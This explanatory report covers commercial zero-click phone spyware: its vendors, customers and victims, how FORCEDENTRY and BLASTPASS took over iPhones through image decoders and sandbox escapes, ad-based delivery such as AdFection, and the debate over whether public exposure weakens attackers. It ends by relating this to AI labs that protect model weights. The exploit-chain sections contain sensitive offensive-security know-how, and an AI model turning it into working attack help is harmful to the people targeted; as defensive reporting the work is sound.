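# Zero-click phone spyware against high-value targets, how it is exposed, and what it means for AI laboratories

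## What zero-click spyware is, who sells it and who uses it

Zero-click spyware is surveillance software that an attacker can put on a phone without its owner doing anything, even opening a link or file. The phone receives a message or call and processes it automatically, and a flaw in that processing gives the attacker control. The owner normally sees nothing. Private companies develop much of this software and sell it to governments, officially for use against criminals and terrorists. Investigators have also repeatedly found it on the phones of journalists, activists, opposition politicians, ministers and diplomats. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group.

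### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with one attack from 2016. On August 10 and 11 of that year, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages on his iPhone that promised "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons. Each message contained a link, which Mansoor did not click. He forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates spyware. Its staff opened the link on their own iPhone and watched unknown software install itself. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) traced the attack to NSO Group's product and named the UAE government as the likely operator.

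A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a device or program that lets someone do what its designers never meant to allow. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), a study of the spyware industry by the company's threat analysts, illustrates one common type with a program that sets aside two digits for a number. If the number is 99 and the program adds one, it stores 00 instead of 100. An error like that can let an attacker write into parts of the phone's memory they shouldn't be able to reach. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In Mansoor's case, the web page behind the link carried an exploit for Safari, the iPhone's browser.

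A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has released a fix. The attack on Mansoor used three. Citizen Lab and the security company Lookout reported all three to Apple, which released a fix about two weeks after the first text message.

A *known-flaw attack* (specialists say "n-day") exploits a flaw that the maker has already fixed, on devices that lack the update. In December 2022 Google found customers of Variston, a Spanish spyware company, attacking Samsung phones in the UAE through a flaw that Google had fixed in its Chrome browser four months earlier. The attackers made sure that their link opened in Samsung's own browser, which ran on an older version of the same code. A phone could have every available update and still be open to the attack, so the distinction between a zero-day and a known flaw is less clear in practice.

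One exploit is rarely enough to control a phone, because each app runs in a *sandbox*, a closed compartment from which it cannot reach other apps' data. An attacker who has taken over the browser is still confined to the browser's sandbox. Attackers therefore use an *exploit chain*, a sequence of exploits that leads from first contact with the phone to full control of it. The chain that Mansoor avoided began by running code in Safari, then used a second flaw to find where the core of the operating system sat in memory, and a third to take control of that core. The chain ends by installing the *implant*, which is the spyware itself.

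Mansoor faced a *one-click attack*, which works only if the target opens a link or file, and it failed because he was suspicious. Google points out that a wary person may refuse even the best lure, so companies that sell access to phones have a commercial reason to offer *zero-click attacks*, which require no action from the target. For example, Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) found that an exploit for iMessage, Apple's messaging service, had put Pegasus on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement in December 2025 and January 2026, with nothing for the owner to see.

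A zero-click attack needs no action from the target, and a zero-day attack uses a flaw that has no fix yet, so an attack can be one without being the other. The Serbian attack may have been a zero-click attack on a flaw that Apple had already fixed. Citizen Lab believes that version 18.4.1 of the iPhone's software fixed the flaw, and The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) dates that version to April 2025. If both are right, the phone had gone without updates for about eight months. But Citizen Lab does not say this, and it writes that Apple fixed the flaw "subsequently", which suggests that the fix came after the attack.

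A zero-click attack can also arrive through an online ad instead of a message. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) reports on investigations into Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that presents itself as an advertising business. The investigators say it worked for the spyware company Candiru and used online ads to target the devices of at least 45 journalists at the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

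### What an implant can read and record

An ordinary app needs the user's permission to use the microphone or read the contacts. An implant installed by a successful exploit chain has root privileges, the highest level of access on the phone, so it doesn't need permission. According to Citizen Lab, Pegasus lets its operator do anything the phone's user can do, and also secretly switch on the microphone and camera.

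The implant meant for Mansoor in 2016 could already record WhatsApp and Viber calls, copy messages from many apps, track the phone's location, and collect its calendar, contacts and saved passwords, including Wi-Fi passwords. Epeius, an Android implant from the Italian company Cy4Gate, lets the operator choose among such functions through plug-ins, of which Google counted 18. Some take screenshots or export emails. Another responds to chosen events, for instance by starting a microphone recording when the owner calls a particular number. According to NSO sales documents from 2013, which were leaked from a competitor, live microphone recording ran only while the phone was idle with its screen off.

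Encrypted messaging does not protect against any of this. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt a message on the sender's phone and decrypt it on the recipient's, so nobody in between can read it, including the app's maker. But the message must be readable on the recipient's phone, and an implant with root privileges can capture it there. One Epeius plug-in copies the databases of Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram, and another intercepts the notifications that messaging apps display. An attacker who controls the phone can therefore read messages from all of these apps without breaking their encryption or finding a weakness in each one.

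The damage extends to everyone who writes to an infected phone. Carlos Dada, director of the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, learned that Pegasus had infected his phone and those of 21 colleagues. He told Google that the outlet lost all its sources on the day it published the finding.

### The trade

The business starts with people who look for vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a good one can report it to the product's maker, often for a reward, or sell it. Brokers buy and resell exploits, sometimes at very high prices. Citizen Lab reports that the broker Zerodium paid one million dollars in November 2015 for an iPhone exploit chain similar to the one in the Mansoor attack.

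*Spyware companies* buy from these people and also employ their own researchers. Google calls these firms commercial surveillance vendors, and Apple calls their product mercenary spyware. The companies sell a single product that combines an exploit chain, an implant, the servers that communicate with it and the software that sorts what it collects. Many sell openly, with websites, job advertisements and stands at trade fairs. In early 2024 Google was tracking about 40 of these companies. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps the connections among 435 entities in 42 countries, many of which are not vendors.

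Four names come up most often:

- **NSO Group** dates from 2010 and develops both its exploits and its implant, Pegasus.
- **Intellexa** is an alliance of smaller firms that the entrepreneur Tal Dilian brought together in 2019. One of them, Cytrox, makes the Predator spyware. Another intercepts Wi-Fi and mobile traffic, and a third researches targets, down to their phone numbers and the type of device they carry. Google is highly confident that a hacking package from Intellexa went to at least eight governments, among them Egypt, Greece, Indonesia and Spain.
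- **Candiru**, also Israeli, has renamed itself several times.
- **Paragon**, a younger Israeli company, sells a product with the name Graphite.

In a leaked proposal from 2021, Intellexa offered a government a one-click exploit chain for iPhones and Android phones. The €8 million base price included up to 100 infections, with no more than ten implants running at the same time. It covered only phones within the customer's own country that used that country's SIM cards; adding SIM cards from five more countries cost €1.2 million. Intellexa would also install the system, train the staff and, for a year, replace any exploit that stopped working because the phone maker had fixed the flaw.

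The price list also includes persistence, the ability of the implant to survive a restart of the phone, for another €3 million. A persistent implant is easier to find, and Google writes that many customers do without it and infect the phone again when they need to.

The *customer* is a government body, such as a police force or an intelligence service. It chooses the target, launches the attack and reads the results. According to NSO documents from 2013, the server that receives the stolen data is on the customer's premises, behind a chain of relays that hides which government is using it. Investigators can therefore often identify the company whose spyware they have found without knowing who was using it. For example, Galina Timchenko, who runs the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, had Pegasus on her phone in February 2023, and the country responsible remains unclear.

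Governments also control who may buy. Israel's Ministry of Defense, for example, has to approve the sale of Pegasus licenses to any foreign government.

Some states do not need to buy spyware because their intelligence services can develop and run their own exploit chains. This report calls such a service a *top-tier agency*. These agencies can still buy commercial tools, and the gap in quality between those tools and their own has narrowed. Google argues that if governments ever had a monopoly on the most sophisticated tools, they no longer do.

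### From text messages to zero-click delivery

Governments were buying spyware well before Pegasus became known. The 2016 attack on Mansoor was the third against him with a commercial product, after one from FinFisher in 2011 and one from Hacking Team in 2012. It became a landmark because Citizen Lab knew of no earlier targeted campaign that had taken over an iPhone remotely. NSO's sales documents from 2013 had already offered zero-click delivery through a special type of text message that made a phone open a link by itself, though many newer phones had begun to ignore or restrict such messages. Public reports of zero-click attacks became regular from about 2019, when WhatsApp disclosed that attackers had installed Pegasus by calling the target's phone, whether or not anyone answered. A series of attacks through iMessage followed.

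Santiago Aguirre, the director of a human rights organization in Mexico City, has been targeted both through malicious links and with zero-click spyware. Pegasus first reached his phone through text messages containing links. The messages were tailored to him, and one sender posed as his student. Aguirre found them in 2017, after recordings of his phone calls had turned up on Facebook and on the radio. In 2022 his phone was attacked again, this time with an infection that required no action from him.

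The Pegasus Project made the trade widely known in July 2021. Forbidden Stories, a media non-profit in Paris, coordinated more than 80 journalists from 17 news organizations, while Amnesty International examined phones for traces of the spyware. Forbidden Stories' *About the Pegasus Project* (2021) describes the basis of the investigation, a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, across more than 50 countries, that NSO's customers had selected for surveillance since 2016. The list included heads of state, activists, journalists and relatives of Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist assassinated in 2018.

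Each of the 50,000 phone numbers on the list indicates that a customer was interested in its owner. Only an examination of the phone can establish whether it was infected, and Amnesty's team could examine only a small share of the phones. NSO maintains that Pegasus exists to collect data from people suspected of serious crime and terrorism.

Pegasus remained in use after the publicity. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that a customer had used it in 2026 against Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the Serbian students. Investigators have counted at least 14 people in Serbia who were targeted with advanced spyware that year. The Hacker News reported that in the summer of 2026 Apple sent people in 110 countries a new round of *threat notifications*, which warn users that Apple believes they have been targeted.

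Zero-click spyware matters to AI companies because their employees carry the iPhones and Android phones that this spyware targets. These companies also guard *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A state could find the weights worth a good deal of effort to steal, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

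## How a zero-click attack takes over a phone

The zero-click attack that outsiders understand best is FORCEDENTRY, which put Pegasus on iPhones through iMessage in 2021. Citizen Lab (2021) discovered it while analyzing a Saudi activist's phone and found that it worked against the latest Apple devices. Citizen Lab shared a sample with Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days. Two of the team's researchers explained how the attack first ran code on the phone (Beer and Groß, 2021) and how it then escaped its sandbox (Beer and Groß, 2022).

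A complete chain has roughly six stages:

| Stage | What the attacker gains | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the phone | The phone processes data that the attacker chose | Limits on what apps accept from strangers |
| Running code | Control of the process that handles the data | Random memory layout, signed code addresses |
| Escaping the sandbox | Use of other processes with wider access | Rules on which processes sandboxed code may contact, and how |
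| Taking over the kernel | Control of the whole operating system | Memory protections, a short list of permitted requests |
| Installing the implant | Ongoing access to messages, microphone and files | Checks that block unapproved software |
| Removing traces | Less evidence for investigators | Logs, backups and crash reports |

Real attacks don't keep strictly to this order. FORCEDENTRY, for instance, deleted evidence before it had left its first sandbox.

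### Reaching the phone

An operator needed only the target's phone number or Apple ID to send FORCEDENTRY. The phone then processed the message without any action by the owner, because a messaging app has to unpack and convert an incoming message before it can display anything. Apple confines much of this work to BlastDoor, a sandbox with very little access to the rest of the phone.

FORCEDENTRY got around BlastDoor through an iMessage feature that made animated GIFs loop endlessly instead of playing once. To make them loop, iMessage created an altered copy of every incoming image whose name ended in ".gif". It did this before the message appeared on the screen and outside BlastDoor, in a process with a looser sandbox.

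The function decoded the picture and redrew it, though Beer and Groß suspect that Apple's programmers meant only to copy the file and change its loop setting. Apple's image library, ImageIO, ignores a file's name and works out the format from the contents. A file with a GIF's name, such as the PDF that NSO sent, could therefore reach any of more than 20 image decoders, some of them for very obscure formats. Beer and Groß estimate that this exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of code to anyone who could send an iMessage.

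### Running code inside an image decoder

The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a compression format from the late 1990s for scans of black-and-white text. JBIG2 saves space by storing each letter shape once and listing where it appears on the page. The copies rarely match the scan exactly, so the format can also store corrections. The decoder applies these with simple logical operations on pixels, for example flipping a pixel wherever the correction has a black one.

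Before drawing, Apple's decoder added up the number of letter shapes in the file to work out how much memory to set aside. NSO's file made the total too large for the decoder's counter, which wrapped around to a small number, just as a two-digit counter goes from 99 to 00. This flaw made the decoder set aside too little memory and write past the end of it. NSO had arranged the memory so that these stray writes changed the recorded size of the page, which let drawing commands read and change memory far outside the page.

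The attackers could now alter memory, but they did not know where anything was stored. iPhones load their software at random memory addresses to make this kind of attack harder, so an exploit has to work out the addresses while it runs. A malicious web page can run JavaScript code to calculate them, but an image has no programming language, and the JBIG2 decoder goes through the file only once.

NSO solved this by building a computer out of the correction step. JBIG2's corrections use the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR, and the file applied them to single bits of memory. XOR with 1 flips a bit, so it works as a NOT. An AND followed by a NOT is a NAND, and circuits made only of NANDs can compute anything that a computer can. The file used more than 70,000 drawing commands to set up a small computer, with circuits that added and compared 64-bit numbers. It used these circuits to search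 the phone's memory and calculate addresses.

As another defense, Apple's chips attach a cryptographic signature to many of the stored addresses that tell a program which code to run next, and a forged address fails the check. At this point, FORCEDENTRY planted a fake data object rather than trying to run its own code. The signatures did not cover this kind of object before iOS 14.5. When the phone discarded the object, it evaluated an expression that NSO had written in one of Apple's built-in languages.

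### Getting out of the sandbox

Apple created that language so that apps could filter lists, for example to keep only the names that begin with "t". In 2007 it extended the language to let a filter call functions elsewhere in the system, which meant a filter could act as a program.

NSO's first filter ran in a process with limited access, so its main purpose was to get a second filter to run in a process with more access. NSO chose the process that manages the phone's mobile service. This process accepts almost any type of data from other processes. Apple had foreseen part of this danger and switched off evaluation for filters that arrive from another process. But NSO packed the second filter inside an unrelated object from an obscure internal library, and the code that unpacked this object switched evaluation back on.

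The escape corrupted no memory. Apple's own code carried out every operation, and Beer and Groß found it hard to say where the features ended and the vulnerabilities began. They concluded that neither signed addresses nor memory tagging, the type of protection on which Apple later built Memory Integrity Enforcement, would have affected the escape. Memory tagging could still have interfered with the overflow in the decoder, which the escape depended on. But Beer and Groß expected attackers to turn increasingly to logic errors as memory protections improved.

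The second filter reported the phone's exact model and software version to the attackers' server, downloaded the next stage, decrypted it and ran it. The published analysis of FORCEDENTRY ends there. Apple responded by limiting what filters can do and by moving all GIF decoding into BlastDoor.

### The kernel, the implant and the traces

The *kernel* is the core of the operating system. It enforces every sandbox and controls access to files and hardware, so an attacker who takes it over can lift those limits. The last two exploits in the 2016 chain against Ahmed Mansoor were meant to take over the kernel.

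Sandboxed code needs the kernel for ordinary tasks such as using memory, so Apple cannot cut it off completely. Each type of request that the kernel accepts is a possible way in, so Apple has been reducing the number of types. Beer (2023) gives an example from Safari, where Apple stopped the process that displays web pages from communicating directly with the graphics hardware. The example comes up in a discussion of a chain of exploits that attackers delivered by malicious link, which Google and Amnesty International discovered in April 2023.

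An attacker who controls the kernel can override the checks that keep unapproved software off an iPhone. The chain can then install the implant, which contacts the operator's server and starts collecting data.

The clean-up can begin much earlier. FORCEDENTRY's first filter searched the folder where iMessage had stored the fake GIF and deleted it. A failed attack may never reach the clean-up. Instead, the process handling the malicious file often crashes, and the phone writes a crash log that can record the device, software version and memory layout. Such logs later helped to explain BLASTPASS, another NSO attack.

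### Why attackers keep returning to images

In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported that the BLASTPASS exploit had been used against an employee of a civil society organization in Washington. It worked on iPhones running the latest software and, like FORCEDENTRY, arrived through iMessage. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) reconstructs it from samples and crash logs that Amnesty International's Security Lab helped to obtain.

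The attachment this time was a pass for Apple's Wallet app, the file type used for boarding passes and tickets. A pass is a bundle of files that includes pictures. This one held two pictures with names ending in ".png", but neither was a PNG. The first was in WebP, a newer format, and exploited a flaw in the WebP decoder. The flaw was of limited use to an attacker because it let NSO write only one small value just past the end of the reserved memory, with almost no choice of what that value was. The decoder then detected the error and stopped.

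Beer was stuck for some time on how anyone could exploit a flaw that ends the attack as soon as it is triggered. The answer was that the phone decoded the pictures in a pass one after the other, and data from the second landed in the memory that the first had disturbed. The WebP file was 5.5 megabytes, but the image took up only about a kilobyte. Nearly all the rest was disguised as information from a camera and served to arrange the phone's memory so that the right things lay next to each other.

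The pass used in BLASTPASS contained correct memory addresses for the target's phone, so NSO had already learned the phone's random memory layout when it built the pass. BLASTPASS therefore did not need a computer made of drawing commands. Beer's working theory is that the attackers first leaked the layout through a separate exploit against HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system. BLASTPASS also got past the signed addresses without forging any, by redirecting the phone to genuine lists of them. This worked because nothing protected the references to the lists themselves.

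Where the pictures were decoded matters for judging Apple's 2021 repairs. Ben Hawkes, a former head of Project Zero, had suggested that the Wallet pass was a way to get the image processed outside BlastDoor. Beer's tests and the first crash logs suggested instead that the attack ran inside BlastDoor. (Later logs revealed a second route outside it, on phones attacked in November 2023, two months after the fix.) So BlastDoor did not keep the attackers out of the decoder, but it did make their escape harder. Beer thinks an encrypted part of the attack very probably contained that escape. The analysts never recovered the separate iMessage that carried the key.

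A case from August 2025 followed the same pattern with a different messaging app. WhatsApp disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-55177, in the messages that synchronize a user's linked devices. It could let a stranger make someone's iPhone or Mac process content from a web address the stranger chose. WhatsApp judged that attackers may have combined it with CVE-2025-43300, a flaw in Apple's software that let a malicious image corrupt memory. Corrupting memory would have given the attackers a way to start running code.

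All three attacks went through ImageIO. Apps across the phone share this library, so attackers may be able to reach a flaw in one of its decoders through several of them. Some of the code is also used in other software, and the WebP flaw affected Google's Chrome too. Google released its fix five days after Apple.

Image decoders attract attackers because they are complicated, they handle files from strangers, and they often run before the owner sees anything. Apple could drop a format as old as JBIG2 from iMessage with little loss, and after FORCEDENTRY it did restrict which formats this route could reach. WebP is harder to give up because so many websites use it. Beer objects that sandboxes make an attack chain longer without necessarily reducing the amount of code a stranger can reach. He wants phone makers to map that code and cut it down.

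### Delivery by advertisement

Attacks through online ads exploit the way those ads are sold. Most targeted ads are sold in automatic auctions that take a split second. When someone opens a page or app, potential advertisers receive data about the device, including identifiers, its internet address and sometimes its precise location. An advertiser can sometimes use this data to bid only when one particular person's device comes up. The ad may contain code, which runs in the browser or app while the ad is displayed. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, points out that both the targeting and the code are ordinary features of the ad business.

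Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (2026) describes AdFection, a technique the Israeli firm Discover-Tech used to turn these features into a delivery service for spyware. Discover-Tech's platform, Controlium, lets spyware companies profile devices in bulk, work out who owns them and infect the ones they choose. According to Smalley, Controlium avoids giving the malicious code, or even a pointer to it, to the companies that serve and display the ads. Those companies would therefore have found little by inspecting the ads.

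Auction data identifies a device but doesn't name its owner, so an operator must still find out which device belongs to the target. One user of Discover-Tech's software, which the researchers call Dark Cartographer, exploited weaknesses at mobile carriers to match advertising identifiers with phone numbers.

The strongest evidence comes from network logs that Al Jazeera gave Citizen Lab. The logs repeatedly show a device contacting a Discover-Tech domain, then a Candiru "validator" server, which checks whether a device is a suitable target, and then a Candiru server that controls implants. The researchers also recovered a spyware file from one of the devices and matched its servers to Candiru. On this basis, they attribute the attack to Candiru with high confidence.

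*How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (Heer, 2026) quotes a CBC News report that at least 45 Al Jazeera devices were infected in 2024 and 2025. Smalley writes of 45 journalists, but the count is of devices, and one person may have several. The recovered file was for Windows, so not all of the devices were phones.

Discover-Tech had left nearly four billion bidding records, covering four months and almost 200,000 apps and websites, on a server that anyone could read. Citizen Lab found that the company's ads had directed millions of devices to Candiru's servers, probably for tracking and reconnaissance. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Zero-click spyware uses ads to target reporters* says that only a subset of people received spyware. Woollacott (2026) goes well beyond this evidence in *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware*,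 which says the company served millions of ads that installed spyware on phones. Researchers also found signs that the ads had appeared on networks at NATO, the US Department of Defense and the International Criminal Court, but an ad can appear on a network without infecting a device, and the number of officials whose devices were compromised is unknown.

Rijo distinguishes Citizen Lab's direct evidence (the logs, the spyware file and the bidding records) from its inference that Discover-Tech existed mainly to connect spyware companies with the ad market. The inference is well supported. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) reports no sign of any legitimate advertising by the company, and reports that Eric Banoun, a co-founder of the surveillance firm Circles, sat on its board from 2020 to 2025. Discover-Tech did not answer Citizen Lab's questions. Google and the trade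 body IAB Europe listed the company as an approved vendor for almost six years before removing it in early October 2026.

Intellexa had developed a similar system, Aladdin, which became public through leaked company documents in December 2025. According to Amnesty International, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*, the documents show that a target only had to view the ad. CyberInsider adds that Aladdin could select a device by its internet address or advertising identifier and show the ad on legitimate websites and in apps. The documents are good evidence of what Intellexa built, but they do not establish that Aladdin infected anyone. Citizen Lab's logs provided proof of infection for Candiru. A week after Citizen Lab's report, *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research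 on using ads to install spyware on iPhones, again without the target clicking a malicious link.

### Which attacks count as zero-click

AdFection is the first confirmed case of zero-click spyware that arrived through targeted ads, as Woollacott's article says. The article's headline wrongly calls the Discover-Tech case the first zero-click spyware found in real use, when it was not even the first at Al Jazeera. In July and August 2020, government operatives used Pegasus to hack 36 personal phones belonging to the network's staff, apparently through an invisible iMessage exploit that Citizen Lab named KISMET.

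An ad that infects a device when it appears is a zero-click attack, because the attacker does not have to persuade the target to do anything. The ad does appear only when the owner opens an app or web page, whereas a message can infect a phone lying untouched on a table. But the owner opens the app or page for their own reasons, and almost any app or page with ads may work, so being suspicious of strange links is no protection. Citizen Lab classifies this kind of attack as zero-click, and Intellexa does so in its own documents.

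If an attacker sends the target a link to a web page that infects the phone as soon as it loads, the attack is one-click, because the target has to open that particular page. A *watering hole* is a website that the target already visits and on which the attacker has planted an exploit. Caution is of little help here, since the site is familiar and nobody has sent a suspicious link, but the attack still works only on people who open that site, so it belongs with one-click attacks. If the attacker instead controls the network and can insert the exploit into whatever page the target opens, the attack is zero-click.

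A precaution that works against one zero-click attack may not work against another. Heer considers an ad blocker mandatory after the Citizen Lab report, and one that stops the malicious ad from loading would also stop the infection. But an ad blocker would not have stopped FORCEDENTRY or BLASTPASS.

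## Four views of what the record of exposed attacks shows

Outsiders know about FORCEDENTRY, BLASTPASS and AdFection because someone detected them. People who study such cases disagree about what they show. Some think exposure is gradually weakening the attackers. Others think spyware companies treat it as a business expense. A third group thinks that mostly careless attackers get caught, while the best go undetected. A fourth thinks an organization with secrets should worry less about its employees' phones than about what those phones can access.

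One person can hold several of these views at once. Google's threat analysts, for example, argue that exposure hurts spyware companies but doesn't stop them, and that many attacks go unexposed.

### Exposure and hardening wear attackers down

When investigators catch an exploit, the phone maker fixes the flaw and the attackers lose an expensive tool. Maddie Stone, then a researcher at Google's Project Zero, called every detected zero-day "the failure case for attackers" in *The State of 0-Day in-the-Wild Exploitation* (2021). Risky Biz News quotes Stone as saying the goal is to "force attackers to start from scratch each time".

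A fix forces attackers to start from scratch only if it is thorough. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) calls a captured zero-day "a gift" and recommends that the software's maker find the underlying error, look for the same error elsewhere in the code and for other ways to reach it, and check whether an attacker could get around the fix. If the maker blocks only the route used in the captured sample, the attacker can reuse much of the earlier work. Of the 41 zero-days researchers detected in 2022, 17 were variants of flaws already public.

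A good fix for a flaw that one spyware company uses may also break another company's exploit. Google reports that different attackers, and honest researchers too, increasingly find the same flaws independently. Broken exploits hurt spyware companies commercially because they promise customers access to phones for a set period. In *Buying Spying*, Google writes that each discovery "costs them development cycles" and can keep them from getting paid.

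Just after the Pegasus Project, the cryptographer Matthew Green objected in *A case against security nihilism* (2021) to experts who shrug off Pegasus because perfect security is impossible. Green agrees that it is impossible, but thinks phone makers have an easier task, which is to make hacking phones on a large scale uneconomical. In his view, NSO had found a "sweet spot" where the risk of losing an exploit chain, combined with the cost of a new one, was low enough to let many customers use the chain on many people.

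An example with invented numbers shows why Green wants to raise both the cost of replacing a chain and the risk of exposing it. If a chain costs €5 million to replace and one use in 1,000 exposes it, each use costs the company an average of €5,000 in lost exploits. If the chain costs €10 million and one use in 50 exposes it, the average is €200,000. At Intellexa's 2021 base price, customers paid at least €80,000 per infection. A company charging that much could easily absorb the first loss but not the second.

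Green wanted Apple to rewrite iMessage in a programming language that prevents memory errors, collect more data on suspicious phone behavior, and adopt memory tagging. Apple has since built its own form of memory tagging into the iPhone 17 generation. Each small piece of memory gets a secret tag, and the phone blocks any attempt to use that memory with the wrong tag. *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, by Apple's security engineers, gives the clearest account of how such a defense is meant to hinder attackers. The aim was to make spyware based on memory corruption "immensely more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain".

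Apple's engineers expect the new protection to make attack chains harder to maintain. Memory corruption flaws used to be largely interchangeable, so a company that lost one could often replace it with another and keep the rest of the chain. The engineers expect the protection to leave attackers with so few workable techniques that breaking one step would often ruin the whole chain, and the attackers would have to begin again "with entirely new bugs". The engineers base this partly on their own failed attempts to rebuild earlier chains on protected phones.

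Apple is also trying to buy attacks before spyware companies do. *Apple announces $2M bug bounty for security exploits* (Ngo, 2025) reports a top reward of $2 million for an exploit chain that spyware could use, and bonuses could bring the total above $5 million. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said the company was "lining up to pay many millions of dollars".

Neither Apple nor Green expects these measures to stop every attack. Green would settle for it if only a few very rich governments could hack phones this way and did so sparingly.

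### Exposure is a business cost

Spyware companies know they will lose exploits, and they plan for it, as Intellexa did when it promised replacements. On this view, a discovery is a setback that the company has already built into its price, and its customers soon have a working product again.

Google's threat analysts make this case most fully in *Buying Spying*, which concludes that public reporting and even lawsuits "are not enough to curb the activities" of spyware companies. When it was published, NSO was still selling spyware despite almost a decade of public reports, US trade restrictions, and lawsuits from Meta and Apple. Other companies had changed their names or dropped out of public view.

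The analysts attribute this to demand. As long as governments want to read people's phones, someone will make money by helping them do it. Buying the tools also protects governments. An intelligence service that loses an exploit it built bears the cost and the embarrassment, but if it bought the exploit, much of both falls on the company that sold it. Google suggests that this protection makes governments more likely to use spyware.

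Almost two years later, in a December 2025 post on Intellexa, the analysts wrote more bluntly that spyware companies "continue to operate unimpeded" despite the scrutiny, and that Intellexa, by then under US sanctions, was evading the restrictions and thriving. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025) reproduces part of the post.

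*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, describes two ways in which attackers have responded to better phone defenses. Some use longer chains of exploits. Others take over only a single app or service, which can require just one flaw and may be enough for an attacker who mainly wants someone's messages. The review attributes more zero-days in 2025 to spyware companies than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began counting.

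An exploit may keep some of its value after it is exposed. In *Apple made strides with iOS 26 security* (2026), Justin Albrecht, a researcher at the phone security company Lookout, describes a second-hand market in which brokers resell an exploit after the flaw is fixed, to people who will use it on phones without the update. Developers and brokers "essentially get paid twice for the same exploit", which offsets part of what the discovery cost them.

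Google's analysts credit exposure with delays, disruptions and sometimes a temporary halt. But they think lasting change has to come from governments, through sanctions, limits on their own spyware purchases and pressure on the countries where the companies are based. Green, by contrast, did not expect governments to act and put the burden on Apple.

### The best attackers go unseen

Stone's remark that a detected zero-day is a failure for the attacker can also support the much gloomier conclusion that the record, being made up of failures, may contain little evidence about attackers who rarely fail. A top-tier agency that attacks a few people with exploit chains it shares with nobody would leave investigators much less to find than a company with dozens of customers.

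Zero-click attacks are especially hard to catch. In a one-click attack, the target receives a link that they can forward to investigators, as Ahmed Mansoor did, and the exploit sits on a server that investigators can visit. Google says a zero-click exploit goes straight to the target, runs briefly, often shows no sign and may hit a part of the phone that the maker didn't know strangers could reach. Nobody publicly disclosed a zero-click zero-day attack from 2022. Google's researchers wrote that this "does not signal a lack of use", because they knew of several attackers who had such exploit chains.

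Patrick Wardle, an expert on Apple security, thinks people assume these attacks are rare because they are seldom documented. In *Apple made strides with iOS 26 security*, he compares calling them "highly advanced" to calling tanks or missiles advanced. The description is accurate, but tanks are standard equipment for an army, and most nations either have iPhone exploits or can buy them.

Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, who work for the phone security company iVerify, go further in *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*. They argue that because Apple assumed iPhone exploits were scarce, it never gave security companies the access they need to monitor iPhones as they monitor computers. As a result, neither those companies nor Apple can see enough to check the assumption. They say that iVerify always assumed attacks were "more widespread than public disclosures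 suggested" and that two leaked sets of iPhone exploits, Coruna and DarkSword, proved the company right.

iVerify sells phone monitoring, so it profits if customers believe this. It had made a similar case a year earlier, after finding very rare crashes on iPhones that belonged to people at political campaigns, media organizations, governments and AI companies. iVerify (2025) said the evidence did not prove an attack, but it called the compromise of phones in the United States "real, not academic or hypothetical". Wardle was one of the outside experts who reviewed the findings.

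Some people who don't sell such products have similar worries. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's cyber emergency team, writes that the implants from these attacks leave few traces and that tools to detect them are lacking. Charrier and colleagues report that spyware companies have become more careful about secrecy, which probably hides some of their attacks. They therefore give both better browser security and this secrecy as explanations for the fall in known browser attacks.

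The iPhone hacking tool Coruna is an example of what investigators may be missing. Schneier, in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, quotes Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, who thinks the US government very likely had Coruna built. Cole calls it the first such tool that the company has seen "spinning out of control" and reaching both foreign adversaries and criminals. It came to light because others used it to attack large numbers of phones.

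By November 2026 iVerify was emphasizing a different group of unseen attacks, those on ordinary phones, often without the latest updates. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company found about one infection per 1,000 consumer scans, mostly by criminals with leaked exploits. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports growing evidence of the same trend. This claim is separate from Wardle's about what governments have. Frielingsdorf himself expects zero-days that work on fully updated phones to remain expensive, which implies that attackers will keep them for selected targets.

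### What a phone can reach matters more than the phone

The fourth view assumes that some attack will succeed. Even Green concedes that phone makers probably cannot close every way in. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever said in response to Green's essay that no realistic amount of money would make a company "perfectly well-matched against a state-level adversary". A company that accepts this has to decide in advance how much an attacker gains by taking over an employee's phone.

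Two companies might each have an engineer with an infected phone. At the first, the engineer can use the phone to approve logins, open internal documents and manage the company's cloud servers. At the second, the phone receives email and chat, but access to the most valuable files requires a separate computer and a colleague's approval. The same spyware could open a path to the first company's secrets, while at the second it would yield only conversations, even though the phone is no harder to hack.

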